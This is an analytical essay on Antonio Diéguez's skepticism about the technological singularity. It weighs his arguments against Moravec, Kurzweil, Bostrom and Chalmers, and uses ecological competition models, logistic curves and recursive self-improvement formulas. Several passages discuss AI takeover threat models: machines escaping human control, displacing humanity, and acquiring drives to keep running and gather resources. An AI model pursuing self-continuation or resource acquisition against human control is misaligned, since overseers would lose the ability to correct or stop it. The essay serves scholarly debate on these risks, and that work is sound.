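# Antonio Diéguez's skepticism about the technological singularity and superintelligence

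## The forecasts of superintelligent machines and Diéguez's first reply, 1965–2001

Antonio Diéguez Lucena is a Spanish philosopher of science who has taught at the University of Málaga since 1984 and has held a chair there since 2010. Spanish readers know him best as a critic of transhumanism, the movement to transform the human species radically through technology. Since 2001 he has also argued that forecasts of superintelligent machines replacing or ruling humanity rest on weak premises.

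That criticism draws on his work in the philosophy of biology and on technological determinism. His *Curriculum Vitae Abreviado* (Diéguez Lucena, 2025) lists three years of biology courses alongside a doctorate in philosophy. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course, which society cannot stop or steer. Diéguez has studied this view at length and rejects it.

### The forecasts

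A superintelligence is an artificial system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines that improve themselves transform civilization in ways humans cannot predict or control, though definitions vary. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes that people use the word loosely for any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, and strictly for a moment when speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses it for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines builds a smarter one. By his rough measure, a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

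The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and people would never need to invent anything again. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

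The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good and gave the event its name. He listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Good's deadline, that period has not yet ended.

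The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated his forecasts from the growth of computing power. Diéguez reports in *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano* that Kurzweil expects a machine to show human-level intelligence in 2029 by passing the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system could escape human control and would likely cause human extinction unless people took great care beforehand.

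### The 2001 article and its failed dates

Diéguez entered this debate well before Kurzweil and Bostrom published their best-known books. In *Milenarismo tecnológico*, Diéguez (2001) criticized Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who expected intelligent robots to inherit the Earth. The title, "technological millenarianism", refers to the religious belief that history is about to end and a new age to begin. Diéguez objects that millenarians have announced the end for over a thousand years, have always been wrong, and have excused a good deal of suffering. He also suspects that the more dramatic forecasts about robots served to attract research money, but says the claims deserve an answer whatever the motive.

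Diéguez mentions the philosophers who doubt that machines can think at all, and finds their arguments plausible but not decisive. For the rest of the article he assumes that machines with more than human abilities will exist some day, and asks whether it follows, as Moravec concludes, that they will displace us.

Diéguez begins with predictions that had already failed. Robert Jastrow, an astronomer at Columbia University, had written in 1981 that competition between people and computers would begin in 1995. At first the two would live in symbiosis, with computers running the economy and people maintaining and reproducing the computers. Once the computers became much more intelligent, they would no longer need people. Diéguez reports this accurately, but Jastrow's timetable was odder than the single date suggests. In *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay published in *Time* in 1978,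 Jastrow expected silicon to begin matching the brain in the 1990s. But he also guessed, from the history of life, that the new species would take about a million years to evolve.

Diéguez worked from the Spanish translation of Moravec's book chapter *The Rovers* (1985), and reports that Moravec thought human-level robots by 1995 improbable but not impossible. The passages Diéguez quotes also appear in Moravec's essay *Robots That Rove* (1984), where Moravec's own estimate is twenty years, which points to about 2004 rather than 1995. The ten-year figure came from people in Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and Moravec called it "unlikely, but not impossible". Moravec's own forecast also failed, but Diéguez could not have known that in 2001.

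The method behind it was simple. Moravec compared the nerve tissue of the retina with software that does similar work on images, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and concluded that a human-equivalent machine would need a million times the power of a mid-sized computer of the day. Computers were getting a thousand times faster per dollar every decade, so two decades would do. (There is a slip in the sum. He turned 10,000 operations a second into 3 million an hour, when the answer is 36 million, and the right figure would have added three or four years.)

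Diéguez's best observation here is that Moravec was still comparing the latest robots with insects fifteen years later. In *Rise of the Robots*, which Diéguez read in a Spanish translation of January 2000, Moravec promised robots with the mind of a lizard by 2010 and of a human by 2040. He explained the delay by writing that, until about 1990, the gains in electronics had gone into making robots' computers smaller and cheaper rather than faster.

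His own estimates support him less well. In 1984 he estimated that a brain was a million times more powerful than an ordinary computer, and that computers would close the gap in twenty years. In 1999 he estimated that the gap was still at least a factor of a million and would take thirty or forty years to close. Computers had become much faster, but his estimate of what a brain does had risen about a hundredfold.

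A missed date shows that a forecaster's method is unreliable, but the predicted event could still happen later. Diéguez has granted superintelligent machines for the sake of argument, so he needs a different objection.

### Three conditions for extinction

Moravec wrote that intelligent machines, "however benevolent", threaten our existence because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ...". A niche is roughly the resources and conditions a species depends on. Diéguez takes the biology literally and asks what would have to be true of robots for them to outcompete us in our niche.

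Diéguez first argues that the question would not arise if each robot were clever at only one narrow task. He thinks this outcome more likely because specialised machines would sell better. Moravec had partly agreed in 1984. He saw that economics favoured specialised arms on assembly lines, but he expected mobile machines to need more general abilities because they would keep meeting unexpected situations. At least in software, the market has since developed differently from what Diéguez expected. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leading companies have competed to sell general-purpose models.

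Suppose, then, that the robots have general intelligence. Diéguez names three further conditions for human extinction at their hands.

The robots must be able to preserve and reproduce themselves, and must want to. Diéguez doubts that they would want to, because a machine, however intelligent, need not develop a desire to go on existing and to multiply. That seems right, but the desire could have another source. Jastrow had pointed out that programmers can put useful drives into a computer, and gave the example of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned faster once Samuel made it look further ahead whenever it was losing. Moravec imagined robot factories in the asteroids that build more robot factories, and the motive he gave for them was human profit, since they "could make someone very, very rich". Others later argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running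 and to gather resources.

The robots must also be able to live without us, which would require them to find their own energy, set their own goals, and form some picture of themselves and their relation to the world. Diéguez calls this a degree of self-consciousness and says it is not obvious that machines can have it, or that they should. The difficulty of meeting this condition depends on what the picture has to contain. Moravec reported that his laboratory's control programs already held a model of the surroundings and the robot's place in them, and used it to choose between possible moves. He called that the beginning of self-awareness. Few philosophers would agree, but such a model may be enough for a robot to find a place to recharge.

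Finally, the robots must need largely the same resources as people do. Diéguez complains that Moravec takes the first two conditions for granted and never discusses this one, on which most of the article's argument rests. Ecologists expect species to compete when their needs overlap, not merely because they share a trait such as intelligence. The more two organisms differ, the less their needs tend to overlap. Moravec had speculated about machines 10³⁰ times as intelligent as humans, and Diéguez argues that creatures so different from us would hardly want what we want. Earth would also be a poor home for them, because oxygen and water vapour would corrode their parts and the thick atmosphere would reduce the sunlight reaching them. They might well leave at the first chance, as a farmer who moves to the city leaves the mice behind in the barn. Diéguez acknowledges that Moravec had considered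 this possibility too.

Moravec had already given an answer on resources in *Robot* (1999), which Diéguez does not cite. The computer scientist Bill Joy quotes the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Moravec wrote that robot industries would compete with one another for "matter, energy, and space", driving prices beyond what people could pay. Robots that need no food or housing could still outbid a farmer for land and electricity. Moravec allowed that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

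This is a serious reply, and Diéguez is right that robots and people have little in common in their needs for food and shelter. But they would draw on the same energy and land for as long as the robots stay on Earth. We can also wipe out a species that does not share our niche. People who dam a river, for example, can wipe out its fish without competing with them for food.

### The ecological model

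Diéguez also argues that even if robots and humans did compete, one need not eliminate the other. Most pairs of competing species that ecologists observe in nature coexist, usually because each has narrowed its niche. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a competition that ended in extinction leaves only one species to observe. Joy quotes an opposite example from Moravec, in which a land bridge joined the Americas and placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years.

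To make the point more exact, Diéguez turns to the Lotka-Volterra model, which ecologists use for two species competing over the same resources. He states its results without the equations. In their textbook form these are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) / K₂

Humans are species 1 and robots species 2. N is the number of individuals, and r is the rate at which a small population grows without the other species. K is the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment could support without the other species. The coefficient a₁₂ measures the burden one robot places on humans, counted in humans. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two robots burden humanity as much as one extra person would. Similarly, a₂₁ measures the burden one human places on the robots.

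If the world is full of robots (N₂ = K₂) and only a handful of people are left, the bracket in the human equation is very nearly K₁ − a₁₂K₂. This is negative when a₁₂ is greater than K₁/K₂, and human numbers then fall however few people remain. By the same reasoning, a few robots can multiply in a world full of people when a₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. These two comparisons give the four outcomes that Diéguez lists.

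| Outcome | a₁₂ | a₂₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive, robots disappear | below K₁/K₂ | above K₂/K₁ |
| Robots survive, humans disappear | above K₁/K₂ | below K₂/K₁ |
| Both survive | below K₁/K₂ | below K₂/K₁ |
| Either may win, depending on starting numbers | above K₁/K₂ | above K₂/K₁ |

Moravec's forecast requires a₁₂ > K₁/K₂ and a₂₁ < K₂/K₁. Diéguez concedes that both would easily hold if robots were much stronger competitors than humans and the environment could support many more robots than humans. But he says that nobody knows the values, so all four outcomes remain possible.

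Some invented numbers show how the model behaves. Let the Earth support 10 billion humans or 100 billion robots, and let a₂₁ be 0.5. The threshold K₁/K₂ is then 0.1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, humans disappear. If a₁₂ is 0.05, both survive, and the human population settles at

N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = (10 − 5) / 0.975 ≈ 5.1 billion,

next to about 97.4 billion robots. That is coexistence, and it is also the loss of nearly half the people the planet could otherwise support. With a₁₂ at 0.099, just under the threshold, the two species still coexist, but only about 105 million people are left. Diéguez is right that competition need not end in extinction. It doesn't follow that the other endings are comfortable.

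The example also shows where Diéguez and Moravec differ. The condition for human extinction can be rewritten as a₁₂K₂ > K₁, so it depends on the burden per robot multiplied by the number of robots. Diéguez's argument that robots and humans have different needs is a reason to think the burden per robot is small. Moravec's argument was about the number of robots. He argued that machines cost less to make and maintain than people do, "so more of them can be put to work with given resources". If the environment can hold a hundred times as many robots, each must impose a hundredth of the burden for humans to be equally safe.

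Diéguez mistakenly says that the species' growth rates are irrelevant to all four outcomes, so that it makes no difference how fast robots multiply. This is true of three outcomes, but in the fourth, where the starting numbers determine which species survives, growth rates can matter too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each species could reach 10 billion alone, that both coefficients are 2, and that humans start at 2 billion and robots at 1 billion. If both grow at the same rate, the robots die out. If the robots grow ten times as fast, they overtake the humans, who then disappear. But if humans started at 8 billion, a small population of robots would die out at any growth rate.

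A larger problem is that the model treats the capacities and coefficients as fixed. They change slowly among animals, but Moravec's machines redesign themselves in every generation. He thought their rate of progress was their main advantage, so a balance that held in one decade might not hold in the next.

The model does support Diéguez's objection to the word "necessarily". He criticizes Moravec for assuming that intelligence alone would make machines our competitors and that the competition would have to end with our replacement. Neither assumption is safe. But early in the article he also promises to show that such forecasts describe very remote possibilities, if not mere fantasies. Not knowing the coefficients doesn't make an outcome remote. To show that it is remote, he relies on the three conditions, and land and energy pose a problem for the third.

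He closes the ecological argument with possibilities that Moravec had overlooked. Machines might outdo us at calculation, data analysis and planning and still lack the independence to be a threat. They might even surpass us in everything, and have preferences about how to carry out a plan, without any voluntary control over their own fate. Or the two species might divide the work, with people keeping the creative work and robots taking the repetitive jobs. Programs that write and draw on request have since made this last possibility look doubtful, but the others remain open. In a long section of the article, he also rejects Moravec's proposed escape, moving human minds into machines, on the ground that a copy of a person is not that person.

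### Determinism and distraction

Moravec wrote about the end of the human species without much regret, since the robots would be our "mind children" and would carry our culture with them. Diéguez finds this attitude disturbing and incoherent. If two species were fighting over one niche, he says, the result would probably be total war, not parental pride. He then asks why anyone would pursue such a project. Following Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who had turned against his field's ambitions, he finds only two reasons given, that worse people will do it if we do not and that technological progress is unstoppable anyway.

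He rejects the first as a morally unacceptable excuse that cannot justify a responsible act. The second, he says, assumes what it has to prove, and experience refutes it, because societies regularly drop lines of technology that face public opposition or other social obstacles. In his view, although we cannot give up technology as a whole, we can refuse the rule that whatever is technically possible must be done, and we can steer development through policy and shared values.

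This is a good argument against determinism in general, though Diéguez names no abandoned technology in the passage. It works less well against Moravec and Vinge, because neither relied on technology having a will of its own. Moravec argued that if the United States stopped, it would soon lose out to Soviet arms or to its trading partners. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because the advantages of automation are so compelling that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. That is a prediction about rivals who do not trust one another. It may be false, but being a poor excuse does not make it false. To answer it effectively, Diéguez would have to show that rivals can agree to hold back and can check that the others are doing so, which he does not attempt here.

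Diéguez also counts only two reasons, leaving out a third that he had reported earlier in the same article. Moravec thought that a species that gave up progress would eventually die out anyway, from a virus, an asteroid or something else that a richer civilization might have survived.

The charge of determinism does not apply to every forecaster. Chalmers concludes only that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", and he counts a human decision to prevent it as a defeater. Diéguez could accept that qualification and still object to Chalmers's premises.

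Diéguez ends the article by warning that talk of robots replacing us draws attention away from dangers that are closer and more real. He writes that people already depend on machines for decisions of great social importance. They accept the machines' built-in purposes without question, let computers into more and more of their lives, and lose track of who is responsible for what. He thinks the result could be a serious loss of human control over human actions, and that this deserves more attention for the time being. He makes the point in a single paragraph and offers no evidence that talk of robots replacing us distracts people from these dangers.

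The habit that Diéguez describes as the nearer danger may not be as separate from the distant one as he suggests. A year earlier, Joy had reprinted a passage in which the first leads to the second. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, and Kurzweil had also used it. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions are better. Eventually society becomes too complicated to run without the machines, and switching them off "would amount to suicide", although nobody has handed them power and they have not seized it.

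## 2016: the case against extrapolating from exponential growth

In 2001 Diéguez took superintelligent machines as given and disputed what would follow from them. In his 2016 essay he asks what reason there is to expect them on a predicted schedule. His main target is Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which he read in Spanish translation.

Kurzweil is an optimist. He thinks people will merge with machines, and that by the end of this century the non-biological part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the biological part. The merger would include mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer.

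Diéguez objected in 2001 that a copy of a person is not that person. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern of mental processes, so whatever continues the pattern is that person. Diéguez (2022) answers in *El volcado de la mente en la máquina* that a machine able to run the pattern once could run it twice, and the two copies cannot both be the original person. He also considers seven views of what keeps a person the same over time. Uploading fails on the three that require the body, the brain or biological life to continue. On three others, which rely on psychology, a coherent life story or a soul, he finds survival possible but doubtful. Only the view that there are no general criteria leaves the possibility open without such doubts. He concludes that on most accounts uploading would amount to death. He also argues that the machine's physical states are not the brain's, so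 its mental states cannot be identical to the person's even if the pattern is the same. But this reasoning would also imply that people do not survive from one day to the next, since their brain states change too.

### Moore's law

Kurzweil's timetable starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a reissue of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, also calls Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's argument.

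Diéguez objects that this "law" is a contingent regularity, because no physical cause or underlying mechanism forces transistor counts to double. Gordon Moore, the engineer who formulated the law and later co-founded Intel, offered it as a target for the industry, and has said he thinks the singularity will never happen. The history of the predicted rate supports Diéguez, since Moore's 1965 article had the count doubling every year and he changed this to every two years in 1975.

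A trend can be a good guide for a while even with no law of nature behind it. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned years ahead around the same target, which helped the trend continue for about half a century. This shared planning is a kind of mechanism, but it works only as long as the companies can afford it.

By 2016 chipmakers were giving up the target set by Moore's law. Diéguez cites a February 2016 report in *Nature* that the semiconductor industry would formally acknowledge in March that the law was nearing its end, mainly for economic reasons. Also in February, William Holt, an executive at Intel, said the company would sacrifice gains in speed for lower energy use. The speed at which processors execute instructions had already stalled in 2004, because faster chips overheat. Diéguez still expected new kinds of processors to bring great surprises, though he thought manufacturers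 might care more about adapting them to users' needs than about raw power.

Diéguez then argues more generally that every known case of exponential growth eventually levels off, and many go into decline. If Moore's law is faltering even for computer chips, there is less reason still to apply it to other technologies. Some technologies stall while others advance quickly, and they face cultural as well as material limits. Diéguez mentions the view that innovation has slowed since the early 1970s, but his argument does not depend on it.

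### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil agrees that Moore's law will end but denies that this matters. According to what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, information technologies as a whole grow exponentially, with a new technology taking over when an old one stalls. His book traces this pattern through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The amount of calculation a dollar could buy kept rising as each technology matured or was replaced. On this account, Intel's trouble in 2016 was to be expected.

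Diéguez answers that growth relaunched in this way must also stop at some point, and that nothing shows it will last until machines can take control of human lives. Kurzweil states flatly that the limit will not arrive before the transformations he describes. Diéguez says Kurzweil has no argument for this beyond confidence in his own law.

That is a little unfair, because Kurzweil also discusses how much computing the laws of physics allow in a kilogram of matter, which is vastly more than a brain does. But this is only the point where growth would have to stop if nothing else stopped it first. A shortage of money or energy, or public opposition, could stop it much earlier.

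In 2016 many believers in the singularity hoped that quantum computing would be the next technology in the series. A conventional bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit can be in a combination of both, which lets a quantum computer do some calculations far faster. Diéguez reported that researchers had so far made only twelve quantum bits work together, for tenths of a microsecond, and that nobody could say how fast the field would progress. His caution was sensible, since the AI systems of the following decade ran on conventional chips.

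### Where the ceiling is

Growth that looks exponential at first and then levels off follows a logistic curve. If the quantity starts at 1 and time t is measured in initial doubling times, its size is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t)),

where K is the ceiling. While N is small compared with K, it roughly doubles with every step. As it approaches K, the growth fades out. The table compares two ceilings with growth that never stops.

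| t | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 | 1,048,576 |

After five doubling times, or ten years for Moore's law, the two curves differ by 3%. Few measurements of a technology are accurate enough to detect that difference. Ten doubling times later, one curve is more than thirty times as high as the other.

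Suppose machines could take control once N reached 10,000, a figure invented for illustration. N would reach that level a little after t = 13 on the higher curve, but never on the lower one. So Diéguez is right that Kurzweil cannot infer his conclusion from the early part of the curve, which shows neither the ceiling nor the level at which machines become dangerous.

The same goes for a confident skeptic. Both curves eventually level off, so anyone who concludes from "all exponentials end" that the singularity is a fantasy has assumed the lower one. Diéguez mostly avoids this mistake, since he says only that it isn't clear where the plateau will come. But he sets the danger level high by asking whether machines will be sophisticated enough to *want* to replace us. Machines might transform civilization well before they are that sophisticated, or without ever wanting anything.

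### The decade since

Claims that Moore's law was dead were about half right. Nvidia's P100, a 2016 processor for AI and scientific computing, has 15.3 billion transistors. The B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, has 208 billion, a doubling roughly every two years. But the B200 is two chips joined in one package, so the number of transistors per chip took nearly three years to double.

Meanwhile, the computing power used to train AI models grew much faster than Moore's law. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that it grew 4.1-fold a year for notable models, doubling about every six months, compared with 1.4-fold a year under Moore's law.

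Much of the difference came from spending, as developers bought more chips and ran them for longer. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the AI company Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This growth has to level off. If spending kept quadrupling every year from its present annual rate of about $40 billion, it would pass $10 trillion a year by late 2030, around a third of the current US economy. But two more years at that pace would still multiply today's spending by sixteen.

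Better algorithms contributed about as much again. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got 0.168 on average. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. The estimate is rough. It rests on three families of models, which between them give anything from no gain at all to fifty-fold.

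More recently, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments.

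Kaplan's data show something close to the handover that Kurzweil described. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and measure its errors as "pretraining loss". They then train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. Pretraining had stopped improving, and reinforcement learning had taken over as the source of gains. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again, so the earlier plateau had not been a permanent limit.

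Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains depend on the amount of computing used, which favours Diéguez. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If many improvements behave like this, algorithmic progress will slow when spending on computing does, and the two sources of growth could stall together. However, the largest models they tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying the result to current models is itself a long extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect exists but guesses that it is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.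 He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

So far there is no sign of a plateau. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues found a similar change, though their method also found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

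Diéguez's cultural limits have also become a current issue. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor how the models behave. If companies kept to such limits, growth could stop at a level people had chosen, whatever the technology allowed.

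### The forecasters' record

People who expected AI to slow down have recently made poor forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

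Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

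This is good evidence against betting on an early plateau, but it covers only 18 months and gives little indication of where the ceiling is. Test scores are also a poor way to find the ceiling, because nobody can score above 100%, so results on FrontierMath will level off whatever happens to the models' abilities. One of the cautious predictions was right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. That fits Diéguez's point that rapid progress in one technology doesn't necessarily bring equally rapid progress in everything else.

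The extrapolators' record is worse over longer periods, as Moravec's missed dates show. Kurzweil's main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have not yet arrived. He kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and he still stands by his forecast according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026. The 2029 date looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2016. The 2045 date is 19 years away, or nearly ten more doublings at the pace of Moore's law. In the table, two curves that are 3% apart differ by a factor of more than thirty ten doublings later.

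## 2016–2017: computing power, intelligence and Bostrom's scenario

In the same 2016 essay, Diéguez asks whether growth in computing power, if it does continue, would bring a superintelligence any closer. He writes that making a machine calculate faster is different from building a mechanical brain with an intelligence comparable to ours.

Some of the people Diéguez is arguing with would agree. Chalmers doesn't count a machine as more intelligent just because it is faster, and in 2010 he thought software was holding AI back more than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, expects extra computers to make an artificial mind faster or to run more copies of it, but is less sure that they would improve the quality of its thinking. The objection therefore applies mainly to Kurzweil. However, Chalmers points out that a modest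 gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

### What machines could not do in 2016

Diéguez adds that an intelligent being may face problems that are not computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure always solves them. He says there are good reasons to think so, but doesn't give them in the essay. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one such problem is deciding whether any given statement of formal logic has a proof. But people have no procedure that always solves this problem either. They prove some statements and fail with others, and a computer can do the same.

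The objection works only if there are problems that people can solve and machines cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks there are, because he believes the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the brain would still be a physical mechanism, so engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes.

Diéguez's next reason was that AI worked only on narrow tasks. He mentioned IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo, which beat champions at the board game Go. Like a pocket calculator, these systems were far better than people at one thing and useless at everything else. He said nobody could foresee when a machine with general intelligence would arrive. His description of AI as narrow was fair in 2016 but is now out of date, because the same model can write software, translate a contract and work on a mathematical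 proof.

He also argued that deep learning, the method behind much of AI's recent progress, involved no great theoretical leap. He says it rests on more powerful computers, very large amounts of data, and Bayes' theorem:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D).

The theorem says how probable a hypothesis H is once we have seen the data D. Diéguez is wrong to make it the basis of deep learning. A neural network turns an input into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of simple units, and each connection multiplies its signal by a weight. During training, a program compares the prediction with the right answer and expresses the error as a number, L. It then uses calculus to find how L would change if each weight w were slightly larger, and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error:

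new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Some researchers interpret parts of this process in Bayesian terms, but it doesn't need the theorem. Watson is also a poor example, since the version that won *Jeopardy!* combined many older methods of analysing text. AlphaGo did use deep learning.

The rest of his account is roughly right. The method of calculating those adjustments became widely known in 1986, and it worked much better once researchers had faster machines and more data. But this weakens his conclusion, because if mostly old ideas and a lot of computing power could take AI from a single board game to general-purpose models, the lack of a theoretical leap was a poor reason to expect AI to stay narrow. New ideas did help, including the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

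Diéguez also appealed to the caution of specialists. In 2006 *AI Magazine* published the views of 25 researchers on the next 25 years of the field. None mentioned a general superintelligence or the singularity. A few mentioned robots with human-level intelligence, and nearly all of those few thought such robots were far off. The 25-year period runs until 2031, and general-purpose models already exist.

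### One ability or many?

In a passing remark in 2001, Diéguez said he preferred to speak of machines with "intelligent mental processes", so as not to assume that intelligence is a single, homogeneous property. If it is several properties, a machine could be far above us in some and below us in others, and it would not be clear what "more intelligent than a human" meant.

*Transhumanismo* (Diéguez, 2017) has a chapter of about sixty pages on superintelligent machines, cyborgs and mind uploading. Much of the chapter returns to his earlier work. Its section on the singularity has almost the same title as one in the 2016 essay, and the book's introduction repeats his 2001 judgment that the forecasts describe very remote possibilities, if not mere fantasies.

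In this chapter, Diéguez asks what we mean by intelligence, according to a review by Gutierro Carrasco (2018). But Gutierro Carrasco reports no detailed answer, and neither do Pérez-Ilzarbe (2018), Labrador Montero (2018) or Serra Olivero (2019) in their reviews. All four reviews share the book's full title, *Transhumanismo. La búsqueda tecnológica del mejoramiento humano*. Labrador Montero says the chapter is mostly about Moravec, Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Serra Olivero notes that the book is for general readers and doesn't go deeply into every topic. Diéguez seems to have raised the question without taking it much further.

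Many researchers think people have a general intelligence that correlates with many different mental abilities. But Chalmers points out that others reject this idea, and that abilities that correlate in people need not correlate in machines. A measure of intelligence might track skill at calculation better than wisdom. Ho and colleagues' single scale of capability would make little sense if a model's skills at different kinds of test were unrelated. Even so, two models with the same score on that scale can have different strengths.

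### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Chalmers gives the best argument for a superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves. He starts from the premise that there will be human-level AI, and argues that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and a superintelligence soon after that.

The last step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the hundredth generation is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he doubts that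 they would set in so soon. He says that even among people, small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what they design.

Chalmers also answers those who deny that intelligence is a single thing. The argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If better programmers write programs that program better still, programming ability will explode, and the consequences will depend on which other abilities rise with it. Chalmers leaves open how many would, but expects enough to make the explosion important. Diéguez's 2001 remark therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though it makes the result harder to predict.

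Bostrom puts the argument into a formula:

dI/dt = O / R.

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it improves. O is "optimization power", roughly the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. At first most of the effort comes from people. Later most of it may come from the system itself, and O then rises with I.

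In the simplest case all the effort comes from the system, so O = I. If the difficulty stays at a constant k, then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = I₀ · e^(t/k),

where I₀ is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = kI, then

dI/dt = I/(kI) = 1/k, which gives I = I₀ + t/k.

The system gets better at improving itself, but the work gets harder at the same rate, so growth is only linear. The table uses I₀ = 1 and k = 1, and adds two other cases.

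| How difficulty changes | Formula for I | I at t = 5 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | e^t | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises with the square root of I | (1 + t/2)² | 12 | 36 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1 + t | 6 | 11 |
| Rises with the square of I | √(1 + 2t) | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses a similar case of linear growth against Bostrom. A system might make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer and longer for new ones. Bostrom does mention that difficulty might rise, although Benthall says he doesn't. Bostrom writes that a fast takeoff could still happen if difficulty rose moderately, provided effort grew quickly enough. In the second row of the table, difficulty rises and growth still speeds up. Even linear growth has no ceiling, so it would delay a superintelligence but not prevent one.

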